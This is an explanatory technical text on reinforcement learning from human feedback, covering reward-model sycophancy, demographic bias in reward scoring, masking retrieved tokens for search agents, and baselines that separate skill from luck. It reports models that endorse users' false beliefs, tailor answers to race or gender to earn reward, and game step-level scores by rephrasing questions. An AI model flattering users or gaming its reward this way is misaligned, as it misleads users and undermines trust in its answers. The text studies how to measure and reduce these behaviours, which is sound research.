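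In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed evidence that reward models favor sycophantic responses. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, then predicted which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though people also tended to prefer truthful responses. The researchers also tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Part of that may reflect a reasonable preference for answers that include an explanation. When the correction included one, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement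 still scored higher 45% of the time.

One of their experiments changed the prompt for the preference model but not for the policy that wrote the responses. Before scoring, they added a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's acknowledgement, to the start of the dialogue. When the preference model then chose the best of several sampled responses, its choices were less sycophantic than without the request. A reward model can therefore score a response under a different prompt from the one that produced it, and the choice of prompt affects which response scores best.

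Some of the taste for agreement is warranted, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the cases by labelling whether each user's claim was valid. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (real users) | Community Alignment (five countries) |
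|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

A preference for agreement is desirable when the claim is factual and valid. The worrying result is the one for Chatbot Arena in the last row, which does not appear in the other two datasets. Penalizing all agreement would weaken the desirable preference as well as the worrying one.

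Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when the second kind changes the policy. Let g(x,y) be 1 if the response endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The KL-penalised optimum then endorses the belief more often than the reference model by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

where both the covariance and the average are over the reference model's responses to that prompt. A prompt offset cancels here too, so only the ranking and spacing of the rewards within the prompt matter. If the bad answer to A is the one that endorses a false belief, the formula gives 0.23, which takes the share of bad answers from 50% to 73%. It gives zero if the reference model never endorses the belief, because training then has nothing to amplify.

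To measure how often the reward favours endorsement, the researchers took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

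Their proposed repair subtracts a penalty λ from responses that endorse a false belief:

λ(x) = max{0, β · log(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the endorsing and the correcting responses. In the example, λ is 1, which lowers the bad answer's score from −2 to −3 and leaves the policy at 50%, so training neither increases nor reduces sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to recognise false beliefs, so someone still has to decide which agreement is unwarranted.

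Comparing responses within a group does not by itself protect against a prompt that changes which response scores best. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) conjectures that, for GRPO to favor an honest answer, that answer must receive a higher reward than the sycophantic answers in its group. The formula for the expected gradient explains why. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) changes the reward itself, with one component for holding a position under social pressure and another for following the evidence in the context. Its groups combine three levels of pressure with two opposite sets of evidence, so the first component discourages answers that shift with the pressure and the second encourages answers that shift with the evidence. But the responses in a group then answer different prompts, so subtracting the group's mean no longer removes each prompt's offset.

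Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect in training. They replaced the reward model with a language model that graded responses by a rubric, and chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make such a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained one small model with a rubric that emphasised it and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, the first set of models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases and the second in 36.9%. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and was still growing at the end. Randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions, so the result shows that the mechanism exists but gives little evidence of how common it is.

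Preference training may also be a smaller cause of sycophancy than this suggests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that dropping an answer when the user objects is largely absent from base models, which have had only pretraining, and present in every later checkpoint. The two studies disagree about base models, which abandoned correct answers 59% to 78% of the time in the first study, but neither supports blaming the reward model alone.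 A finished model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence about its reward model. Testing the reward model directly requires holding the response fixed and changing the prompt.

### Scoring the same response under two prompts

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, looking at race and gender. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy persists in five current reward models, including this one, and resists a simple correction to the models' internal representations.

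The researchers built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a person as black or white, or as female or male. One language model wrote the pairs from existing datasets, and another labelled them using a policy they had developed with domain experts. Of 2,582 pairs, 1,737 were *invariant*, meaning both versions should get the same response, as with a request for cooking instructions. Another 379 were *dependent*, meaning the responses should differ, as with requests for notable female or male filmmakers. The remaining 466 were *agnostic*, meaning the responses could reasonably be the same or different, as with advice before a blind date.

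For the test, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt in the invariant pairs and scored every response under both versions of its prompt. They kept only responses without any demographic words that would need changing, so the reward model read exactly the same response both times. Any difference in score therefore came from the prompt:

| Score under the white or male prompt minus score under the black or female prompt | Race | Gender |
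|---|---|---|
| All responses | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Responses sampled under the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Responses sampled under the black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |
| Share of comparisons in which the white or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |

The reward model scored the same words about 0.24 higher when the prompt described a white or male person. Most of this difference applies equally to every response to the same prompt, so GRPO subtracts it.

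The difference between the second and third rows does not cancel. Suppose that the white prompt adds c to every response and that a response gets a further bonus b when scored under the prompt it was written for. Then a response sampled under the white prompt should score c + b higher there than under the black prompt, and a response sampled under the black prompt should score c − b higher:

c + b = 0.331 and c − b = 0.153, so c ≈ 0.24 and b ≈ 0.09

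For gender, the same calculation gives c ≈ 0.23 and b ≈ 0.15. Demir and colleagues call b the own-prompt bonus. It is half the average context interaction between responses written for the two prompts, and that interaction is about 0.18 for race and 0.29 for gender. The task in these pairs is the same whichever person the prompt describes, so the interaction is unwarranted. It rewards the policy for tailoring its answers to the person's race or gender.

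The measured bonus is small, but the responses contained little that could earn it. Demir and colleagues had fine-tuned the policy that wrote them on 10,000 conversations with no reference to people, to keep it neutral. Excluding responses that mentioned gender or race also removed the most obvious kind of tailoring. The bonus could grow once training reinforces responses that earn it.

### Four ways to connect the two prompts

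GRPO treats the two prompts in a pair as separate problems and never compares them. Demir and colleagues tried four objectives that connect them. Here, x and x′ are the two prompts in an invariant pair, y is a response to x, and y′ is a response to x′.

Response matching adds a penalty to GRPO's loss when the policy predicts different next tokens under the two prompts:

L_match = L_GRPO + λ · E[(1/|y|) · Σ_t D_JS(q_t, q′_t)]

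Here q_t and q′_t are the policy's next-token probabilities under prompts x and x′, given the same preceding text. D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. The penalty does not depend on the reward model, but it applies to harmless differences, such as "he" and "she", as well as harmful ones. It also compares the two prompts only after identical text. When the policy writes freely, a small early difference changes the text that follows, and the two responses become increasingly different. In three sample pairs in the paper, the divergence between the policy's predictions was below 0.007, while the divergence between the finished responses was 0.23 to 0.28.

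The other three objectives are based on rewards, so they don't penalise a harmless change of wording that leaves the score unchanged. Two of them use a function τ that swaps the demographic words in a response and keeps everything else. For example, τ turns "The female patient should schedule a follow-up. She can call tomorrow" into the same advice for a male patient.

Reward symmetrisation scores each response under both prompts and takes the average:

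r_pair = ½ · [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

Prompt offsets cancel as usual, and the average also removes the interaction between the two prompts. Applying τ twice restores the original response, so a response and its word-swapped version get the same averaged reward whichever prompt produced them.

That makes the rewards consistent, but it doesn't ensure that the policy behaves consistently, because the objective never compares what the policy writes under the two prompts. Averaging also doesn't account for the gap between a response's two scores. A response that scores 10 under its own prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats one that scores 5 under both. If the policy is more likely to write the first response under one prompt, perhaps because of a stereotype learned in pretraining, training can reinforce it there while rarely sampling it under the other.

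Reward expectation matching makes that comparison through the average rewards μ and μ′ of the responses to x and x′. It minimises

½ · (μ − μ′)², where μ = E[r(x, y)] and μ′ = E[r(x′, y′)]

The gradient of this loss is (μ − μ′) times the gradient of μ, minus (μ − μ′) times the gradient of μ′. It therefore lowers the reward of the prompt that is doing better and raises the other. In training, each response to x gets

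z_i − α · (r̄₋ᵢ − r̄′) · (r_i − r̄₋ᵢ)

where z_i is the usual GRPO reward, r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the other responses to x, and r̄′ is the average reward of the responses to x′. The average r̄₋ᵢ leaves out the scored response, as in RLOO. Responses to x′ get the mirror image of this formula, and α sets the strength of the correction.

This comparison brings back the prompt offset that GRPO had removed. If the reward model gives every response to a white user an extra 0.24 points, identical answers to both users get different average rewards. Equalizing the averages then requires slightly worse answers for the white user, and a larger offset would make those answers seriously worse. Even without an offset, two sets of responses can have the same average reward and differ considerably in content.

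The fourth objective, transformed reward expectation matching, avoids the offset by making each comparison under a single prompt:

½ · (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ · (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

For a female and a male prompt, the first term compares the average score of the responses written for the woman with that of the responses written for the man, reworded to refer to a woman. Both sets are scored under the woman's prompt, so an offset on that prompt raises both averages equally and cancels. The second term makes the same comparison under the man's prompt. Apart from the effect of the swapped words, the two differences add up to the average context interaction between the two sets of responses, so the objective penalises the policy for writing answers that exploit the own-prompt bonus.

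Each response to x now has two rewards, r_i under its own prompt and r_i^τ = r(x′, τ(y_i)) under the other. Write r̄^τ for the average of the second kind over the responses to x, and r̄′^τ for the corresponding average over the responses to x′, rewritten and scored under x. The training reward is

z_i − α · (r̄₋ᵢ − r̄′^τ) · (r_i − r̄₋ᵢ) + α · (r̄′ − r̄^τ₋ᵢ) · (r_i^τ − r̄^τ₋ᵢ)

The altered running example shows how the three reward-based objectives differ. Treat A and B as an invariant pair, with no words to swap, large groups and α = 0.1, the value that Demir and colleagues used. The table gives the training reward of the good answer minus that of the bad answer:

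| Training reward | On A | On B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, policy at 50% good answers | −2 | +2 |
| Reward symmetrisation, 50% | +2 | +2 |
| Reward expectation matching, 50% | −2.65 | +0.7 |
| Transformed matching, 50% | −2 | +2 |
| GRPO, policy at 20% good on A and 80% on B | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Transformed matching, same policy | −2.2 | +2.2 |

Symmetrisation fixes the example because the good answer averages 1 over the two prompts and the bad one 0.5. But this depends on the numbers. If the bad answer to A scored 0 instead of −2, it would average 1.5, and the policy would learn the bad answer on both prompts. Plain matching makes matters worse on both prompts because it treats the offset of 6.5 as a difference in answer quality. The example exaggerates this problem, since Demir and colleagues measured a shift of only 0.24.

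Transformed matching does nothing at first, because the policy behaves identically on both prompts, leaving no difference to penalise. As the behaviour diverges, it starts to oppose GRPO's push towards the bad answer, but never enough to reverse the update. Its correction to the gap on A is at most 0.5, while GRPO's push is always at least 2. At this strength, transformed matching can only slow the divergence, because the reward model still ranks the two answers to A the wrong way round.

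### What happened in training

Demir and colleagues trained a neutral 4-billion-parameter model on invariant pairs for 1,000 steps, using ordinary GRPO or one of the four objectives, with 16 responses per prompt. They divided the data into four parts and evaluated each trained model on a part left out of its training.

Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful but also widened the differences between groups. On DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan, the trained model had the largest gap between groups and the lowest accuracy on questions where the correct answer treats both groups equally. The researchers then scored the responses written for each group, and the rewritten responses for the other group, under the same prompt. The two sets of scores were nearly the same before training and diverged during it. This is the best evidence that the own-prompt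 bonus contributed to the wider differences, because it shows that the policy learned responses that the reward model scores higher only under the prompt that names the group.

All four objectives reached about the same reward as GRPO on prompts that mentioned no demographics. The results differed more on open-ended answers. Three language models graded these answers for differences in substance, tone and assumed ability, and for unrequested remarks about race or gender. GRPO scored lowest on all four criteria. When asked how a typical female chef is educated, the model trained with GRPO praised women's strength in plant-based cuisine.

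Response matching did well on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks but much worse on open-ended answers. When asked how to reach a savings goal, its model told a white user that race was irrelevant and directed a black user to black-led financial institutions and churches. Symmetrisation reduced stereotypes and differences in tone but added whole paragraphs about the user's gender or race. A woman who asked about mortgages was told that women often prefer fixed rates, while a man got a plain comparison. The researchers suggest that such commentary scores well under both prompts, in which case averaging would not discourage it. Plain expectation matching still produced differences in substance and remarks about identity. The transformed version had the highest overall score, and its remaining faults were mostly unnecessary disclaimers.

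No method restored the starting model's invariance. Even with the transformed objective, the average difference between a group's own responses and the rewritten ones grew from near zero to between 0.41 and 0.97 reward points. Raising α to 0.2 narrowed the DiscrimEval gap further, but it lowered the reward, the accuracy on equal-treatment questions and the graders' scores. Returning to the starting model would not have solved the problem either, because that model was neutral but unhelpful.

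The conclusion depends on the benchmark. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test for stereotypes, all the trained models looked less biased than the starting model, including the one trained with ordinary GRPO. The open-ended scores also have weaknesses, since each grader saw only one response and had to estimate how it would judge the same answer if the prompt had described someone else. The three graders gave identical scores 81% of the time, but most scores were near the maximum, and agreement beyond chance was only fair. The experiment used only one reward model, one small policy, and two demographic comparisons.

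### What counts as the same prompt

Scoring under swapped prompts works only as well as the swap does. The rules behind τ replace words such as "woman", "father" and "Ms.", choose between "him" and "his" from the neighbouring words, and leave phrases like "Black Friday" unchanged. They do not change names or implicit cues, so a response that refers to "Maria" would keep the name under the male prompt. They also swap words about people other than the user, which turns advice about a man's son into advice about a woman's daughter. A language model could rewrite responses more intelligently, but Demir and colleagues decided against using one because it would require an extra call for every sampled response and could introduce demographic differences of its own.

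Deciding which pairs should match is harder. The researchers label requests with a positive framing as invariant by default, and a dependent label has to name the specific content that should differ. They accept that these choices are contestable, and plan to release the prompt pairs without their grading rubrics and data splits to avoid presenting the labels as ground truth.

They also trained on a mixture of invariant, dependent and demographic-free prompts, applying symmetrisation or the transformed objective only to the invariant pairs. Ordinary GRPO lowered the graded quality of the dependent answers, but both methods preserved it and still improved the open-ended answers on invariant pairs. However, the DiscrimEval gap grew as large as under ordinary GRPO, and the transformed objective was less accurate than ordinary GRPO on questions where the right answer treats groups differently.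 The penalty on invariant pairs may therefore have discouraged warranted differences on other prompts.

It can be hard to tell whether a pair of prompts is invariant or dependent. In one example labelled invariant, a user asks how to help their black grandmother choose a plan under Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The model trained with ordinary GRPO mentioned disparities in black patients' access to care and quality of care, and recommended searching for a "Black Medicare navigator". Its answers to this pair of prompts scored 47 out of 100, while the model trained with the transformed objective gave more uniform answers, which scored 95. But the grandmother's family might well want to know about the disparities, and under the labelling policy a pair is dependent when race changes a health or risk assessment.

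## Inserted text, and baselines that use later events

In most of the examples so far, the policy writes its whole response after all the context has arrived. A search agent instead writes a query, receives passages from a search engine, and then writes another query or an answer. Training can mistakenly treat the passages as text the policy wrote, and it can mistakenly credit the query for the passages' effect on the final score. Leaving the inserted tokens out of the update corrects only the first error.

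### Masking inserted tokens

Suppose an implementation applies the policy-gradient formula to every token in the transcript. For an inserted token d with preceding text h, this adds the advantage times ∇θ log π(d|h). The proof that offsets average out requires the policy to sample the token, but here the search engine supplies it from some other distribution R(d|h). The average of the score function is then

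E_R[∇θ log π(d|h)] = −∇θ KL(R(·|h) ‖ π(·|h))

which is generally not zero. It is the gradient for imitating the passages. A positive advantage trains the policy to write text like the passages, and a negative one trains it to avoid such text. Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't solve this, because passages from successful episodes still become more probable than passages from failed ones.

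The loss mask prevents this by setting the loss terms for inserted tokens to zero. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) explains that without the mask, the model learns to generate external content instead of learning when and how to search.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the mask in *Search-R1*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with PPO to answer factual questions using passages from Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% across seven benchmarks with the mask and 34.3% without it. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% with and 26.2% without, though it did slightly better without the mask on two of the seven. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which replaces the search engine with a language model, reports a smaller difference for another 3-billion-parameter model,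 36.1% with the mask and 34.5% without it.

Other search agents use the same mask. *R1-Searcher* (2025) treats retrieved documents as observations of the environment and excludes them from the loss. *R-Search* (2025) masks the documents but trains on the "evidence" that the policy writes from them, because the policy sampled those words.

The mask doesn't change the reward, which still depends on the passages. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) keep the mask and point out that GRPO still gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so it punishes a good query in a failed episode and rewards a wasted query in one that succeeds by luck.

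One of Jin and colleagues' experiments may show this second error. With the mask in place, they inserted five passages per search instead of three, and average accuracy fell from 43.1% to 40.0%. They suggest that irrelevant passages may have made the policy less likely to use what it retrieved. If so, the policy learned to rely less on searching because of a weakness in the search engine. But extra irrelevant passages also make questions harder at test time, which could explain the drop too.

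### Crediting a step for its prefix

A policy may also have to continue text it did not begin, such as a stronger model's half-finished proof. Training should mask those tokens too, but the quality of the prefix still affects the final reward. The prefix acts as a long prompt, so subtracting the mean reward of a group of continuations from the same prefix removes the offset it adds to the reward.

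Methods that score individual steps can bring the offset back. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. To train one without human labels, developers often sample several completions after a step and count how many reach the correct answer. For a prefix s and a step a, the score then estimates

Q(s,a) = P(correct final answer | s, a)

This number depends on the prefix as well as the step. Write V(s) for the policy's chance of success before it takes the step. The step's own contribution is the advantage:

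A(s_h,a_h) = Q(s_h,a_h) − V(s_h) = Q(s_h,a_h) − Q(s_{h−1},a_{h−1})

The second equality holds because nothing random happens between steps, so the chance of success before step h equals the chance after step h−1.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two steps from different prefixes. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and the other raises it by 0.20. If, for example, the first prefix starts at 0.80 and the second at 0.30, scoring each step by the chance of success after it gives 0.75 and 0.50, so the harmful step scores higher. If someone else wrote the prefixes, most of the 0.75 is credit for their work.

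This would do no harm in an exact policy gradient, because V(s) cancels like any other offset. It matters when a method compares steps from different prefixes, as beam search does when it keeps only the few most promising partial solutions. In the example, beam search would keep the solution that just got worse.

Prefixes also matter when training adds up the scores of successive steps. Suppose the policy restates the question at a point where the chance of success is 0.9. If each step's score is the chance of success, the restatement adds 0.9 to the total, and so does each repetition. If the score is instead the change in that chance, each restatement adds zero. Over a whole solution, the changes add up to the final result (1 or 0) minus the chance at the start, so padding doesn't raise the total. Setlur and colleagues saw a failure of this kind when they trained on step scores based on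 a strong model's chance of success. The resulting policies only rephrased the question.

### Evidence from process advantage verifiers

Setlur and colleagues trained *process advantage verifiers* to predict the change in the chance of success, and added this prediction to the usual outcome-based score. They measured the change for a second policy, called the prover, because adding the trained policy's own advantages would give the same expected update as the outcome reward alone.

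A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds from almost any prefix. Suppose a prover makes K attempts with the original policy and succeeds if any of them does. If the policy's own chance of success is Q, the prover's is 1 − (1 − Q)^K. A step that raises Q from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the prover's chance by 0.42 with K = 4 but by only 0.03 with K = 32. Setlur and colleagues found that K = 4 worked best in search.

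The experiments used competition maths problems and Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Beam search with the verifiers was over 8% more accurate than sampling complete solutions and choosing the one an outcome reward model scored highest. It was also eight times as compute-efficient as beam search with step scores alone. In reinforcement learning, adding the verifiers to the outcome reward improved accuracy by more than 6% and required five to six times fewer samples. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of subtracting the prefix's value, because the verifiers also add information from a second policy. The policies that only rephrased the question are more direct evidence against raw step scores.

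Later results for search agents also favour crediting each step with the change in the chance of success. VinePPO estimates that chance before and after each step by sampling fresh continuations from both points. Surio and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model trained with VinePPO averaged 40.8% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 37.4% when trained with GRPO. VinePPO generated 3.2 times as many tokens as GRPO, but doubling GRPO's tokens raised its average only to 38.1%.

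Estimating the change with a learned model takes less compute but is riskier. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models can be biased and miscalibrated, and that a policy can learn to exploit them. Subtracting one prediction from another removes only the error they share, as with PPO's critic.

### Skill and luck

The retriever in Surio and colleagues' experiments always returns the same passages for the same query, so the change in the chance of success still equals the query's advantage. Real tools are less predictable. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) notes that they may return incomplete, outdated or wrong output, and that these errors often spread through the rest of the episode. When the result of a query is random, the change in the chance of success includes both the query's advantage and the luck of the result.

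Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, separate the two parts. Let s′ be the situation after the tool has responded, and ignore discounting and rewards before the end. Then

V(s′) − V(s) = A(s,a) + B(s,a,s′)

A(s,a) = E[V(s′) | s,a] − V(s)

B(s,a,s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s,a]

A is the agent's skill, measured before anyone knows how the tool will respond. B is luck, the amount by which the actual response was better or worse than that action could expect. Adding up the steps splits the final reward G into three parts:

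G = V(s₀) + Σ_t A(s_t,a_t) + Σ_t B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})

Pan and Schölkopf split the return into the average reward from the starting point, the total skill and the total luck. In their example, two people buy lottery tickets and one wins. The two choices of numbers were equally good, so the difference in winnings is entirely luck.

A search service that sometimes fails shows how this affects training. Suppose it is down in 20% of episodes, whatever the policy does. The policy writes a precise query half the time and a vague one otherwise, and the episodes end with these scores:

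| | Service up (80%) | Service down (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise query | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Vague query | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Policy's average | 5.75 | 2 | 5 |

The precise query has an advantage of +1 and the vague one −1. But if the policy writes a precise query during an outage, the expected score falls from 5 to 2. Of that −3 change, +1 is skill (the precise query) and −4 is luck (the outage), so a method that credits the whole change to the query would penalize the better query.

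Luck averages to zero for each action, so subtracting B would not change the expected update. Computing B requires knowing how the environment might have responded, so Pan and Schölkopf train a model of the environment. As with ESPER, training such a model is feasible for small games but much harder for search results or user messages.

### Baselines that use recorded events

Such a model is often unnecessary because the training system can record what happened. A developer who knows afterwards that the service was down during an episode can compare that episode with others in which it was also down.

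*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea for computer systems. In its main example, jobs of random size arrive at random times, and an agent assigns each job to one of two servers. The reward falls as jobs wait. Even after a sensible decision, a burst of large jobs can fill both queues and produce a terrible reward. An ordinary value function doesn't help much, because it uses only the queue lengths at the time of the decision. The paper's baseline also uses the actual sequence of later arrivals.

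Such a baseline uses information from the future, which the agent could not have had, so one might expect it to bias the update. It does not, provided that the arrivals are exogenous. Let ω be what the policy observes at some step, a its action, and z the whole sequence of inputs from that step on. The independence lemma is

P(z,a | ω) = P(z | ω) · π(a|ω)

The policy chooses a using only ω, and the future inputs depend on earlier inputs but not on the action. Once ω is known, the action therefore gives no further information about z. Now take any baseline b(ω,z), and let ρ(ω,z) be the frequency with which ω and z occur together. The baseline's contribution to the expected update is

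Σ_{ω,z} ρ(ω,z) · b(ω,z) · Σ_a π(a|ω) ∇θ log π(a|ω) = 0

The inner sum is zero, as it was for the prompt offset. Mathematically, the future inputs behave like an extra part of the prompt that the policy could not condition on.

In the load-balancing problem, the input-dependent baseline reduced the variance of the gradient 50-fold and raised the test reward by 33%. The best rule is to choose the shorter queue, and only the policy trained with this baseline came close to learning it. Mao and colleagues also show that the reduction in variance can be arbitrarily large. In a toy problem where a walker chooses its steps and random pushes also move it, the reduction is proportional to the variance of the pushes.

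The same baseline works for the outage. Training subtracts 5.75 when the service was up and 2 when it was down. The precise query then gets +1.25 or 0, which still averages +1, and the vague query gets −1.25 or 0. If the score function is +0.5 for the precise query and −0.5 for the vague one, the expected gradient is +0.5 with either baseline. Its variance falls from 0.625 with the single average of 5 to 0.0625 with the two separate averages.

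The averages are easy to estimate when the service has two possible states, but a long sequence of arrivals is harder to use. Mao and colleagues tried a recurrent neural network that read the whole sequence, but it gave no significant improvement over an ordinary baseline. They got better results by replaying the same inputs several times and fitting a baseline to those episodes. They fitted it on half of the episodes and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves, so that no episode influenced its own baseline. On three simulated robots with random disturbances, this improved test rewards by between 25% and a factor of three.

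### Giving a group the same faults

For a language model, the simplest way to replay the inputs is to give every episode in a group the same faults. The group's average reward then estimates the baseline for that set of faults. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) tested this on a 2-billion-parameter agent that handles customer requests in a simulated back office. Faults such as outages, rate limits or outdated data affected a quarter of eligible tool calls.

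Two episodes that share a random seed can still face different events once their actions differ, because the fifth random number may decide a database outage in one and a rate limit in the other. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) solves this by tying each random number to the event it decides. Sakib ties faults to the tool, the resource and the number of earlier attempts, but not to the wording of the request, so an agent can't escape an outage by rephrasing.

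The faults accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance in rewards before training and 44% to 53% afterwards. Sharing faults within groups reduced gradient variance by 40% to 63% at the eight checkpoints tested. The effect on learning was less clear. After 100 steps, agents trained with shared faults completed 66.8% of test tasks under faults, compared with 61.8% for agents trained with independent faults. Sharing was ahead at the end in all three pairs of runs, but in one pair it showed no benefit over the course of training, so the experiment did not meet the criterion Sakib had registered in advance.

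Sharing can also increase the variance of the gradient. Sakib considers a grader that wrongly fails 10% of correct answers. If all eight episodes in a group share this error, the whole group loses its training signal, whereas independent errors leave some of it. In a two-action problem, sharing made the reward differences 9% less variable but the gradient 2.2 times as variable. Tool faults had a similar side effect. In more than half of the groups with shared faults, every episode received the same reward, compared with about 13% of the others.

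The proof that sharing adds no bias covers the leave-one-out baseline. It also covers the plain group mean, up to the usual scaling factor. It does not cover GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, because sharing faults also changes that standard deviation.

### When hindsight reveals the action

Mao and colleagues knew in advance which inputs were exogenous. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition that applies to any hindsight information. In its example, Alice plays soccer with strangers and makes several mistakes, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. An ordinary update would reinforce everything Alice did, including her mistakes. Before the game, Alice could only have guessed that her team had an even chance of winning. Afterwards she knows how good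 Megan is, and a baseline that includes Megan's skill would predict a win, leaving little to credit to Alice. Including Megan's skill in the baseline is legitimate because Alice's play did not affect it.

Let Φ be any information available in hindsight, and V(x,Φ) the average reward given both x and Φ. If Φ is independent of the action given x, then

E[(G − V(x,Φ)) · ∇θ log π(a|x)]

is the correct policy gradient. The average squared size of G − V(x,Φ) is also no larger than that of G − V(x). As Sakib's example shows, less variable advantages don't guarantee a less variable gradient.

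If Φ does depend on the action, the baseline needs a correction:

G − [π(a|x) / P(a|x,Φ)] · V(x,Φ)

P(a|x,Φ) is the probability, judged in hindsight, that the policy took action a. Averaging over the actions that could have led to Φ cancels this probability and leaves Σ_a π(a|x) ∇θ log π(a|x), which is zero. The correction requires that Φ never rules out an action the policy might have taken. It can add a lot of noise when Φ makes the action taken look improbable, because the ratio π(a|x)/P(a|x,Φ) is then large.

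Without the correction, the bias can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose the search service is down half the time. Searching leads to a score of 7 when it works and 2 when it fails, for an average of 4.5. Answering from memory always scores 5, so it is slightly better. The policy does each half the time. Here are two baselines that both seem to adjust for outages:

| Information in the baseline | Average advantage of searching | Average advantage of memory |
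|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Whether the service was down | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Whether an error message appeared | +0.67 | −0.67 |

The service is down equally often whatever the policy does, so its status is a valid input to the baseline. An error message, however, appears only if the policy searched. A baseline that uses the message therefore compares each failed search only with other failed searches, which sets its advantage to zero. Successful searches still get a positive advantage, so the policy learns to rely on a service that fails half the time. The correction can't be applied here either, because an error message never appears when the policy answers from memory.

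In the extreme case, Φ includes the reward itself, and every advantage is zero. Mesnard and colleagues describe this as a form of learned helplessness, as if every outcome were due to chance.

### Learning what counts as luck

Mesnard and colleagues also train a neural network to extract Φ from the complete episode. The training objective rewards information in Φ that predicts the return and penalises Φ if a classifier can use it to predict the action. In their test task, an agent must pick up a key, then collect apples of random value, and finally open a door for a small reward. The randomness of the apple rewards makes the benefit of the key hard to detect. An ordinary actor-critic method needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the hindsight method learned the task quickly and reliably.

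The independence penalty is the hindsight method's main weakness. In a simpler problem with very little noise, the method did worse than the ordinary policy gradient because some information about the action leaked into Φ. Weakening the penalty made the results much worse. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on a version of this problem. The hindsight method handled noise better than the ordinary policy gradient, but its results varied considerably from run to run. They suspect the penalty makes training unstable.

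An earlier method, hindsight credit assignment, measures how much more or less likely an action becomes once the outcome is known. It fails if the outcome contains no information about the action. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) constructs a case where this happens: the first of 100 actions leads either to a task of skill or to a coin toss, and both end with the same final observation. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes HCAPO, a recent extension of hindsight credit to language-model agents.

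### Which variables a baseline may use

For a search agent, whether an event may enter the baseline depends on which of the policy's words the baseline is for:

| Event | Baseline for the query | Baseline for the answer written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Service status, recorded whether or not the policy searches | Yes | Yes |
| Error message in the transcript | No | Yes |
| Rate limit caused by the policy's earlier searches | Yes | Yes |
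| Rate limit caused by this query | No | Yes |
| Random draw that affects the ranking of results | Yes, if independent of the query | Yes |
| Passages that the search returned | No | Yes |
| Final score of the same episode | No | No |

The last column is mostly "yes" because these events are already fixed context by the time the policy writes its answer.

A random search result depends partly on the policy's query and partly on chance. Suppose the search engine finds the ten best passages for a query and shows one of them at random. The random draw is independent of the query, so the baseline can use the rank of the passage shown. It should not use the passage itself, because a passage about a singer's birthplace is good evidence that the policy asked about the singer. If it did, a query that finds better passages would also raise the baseline and lose credit for finding them.

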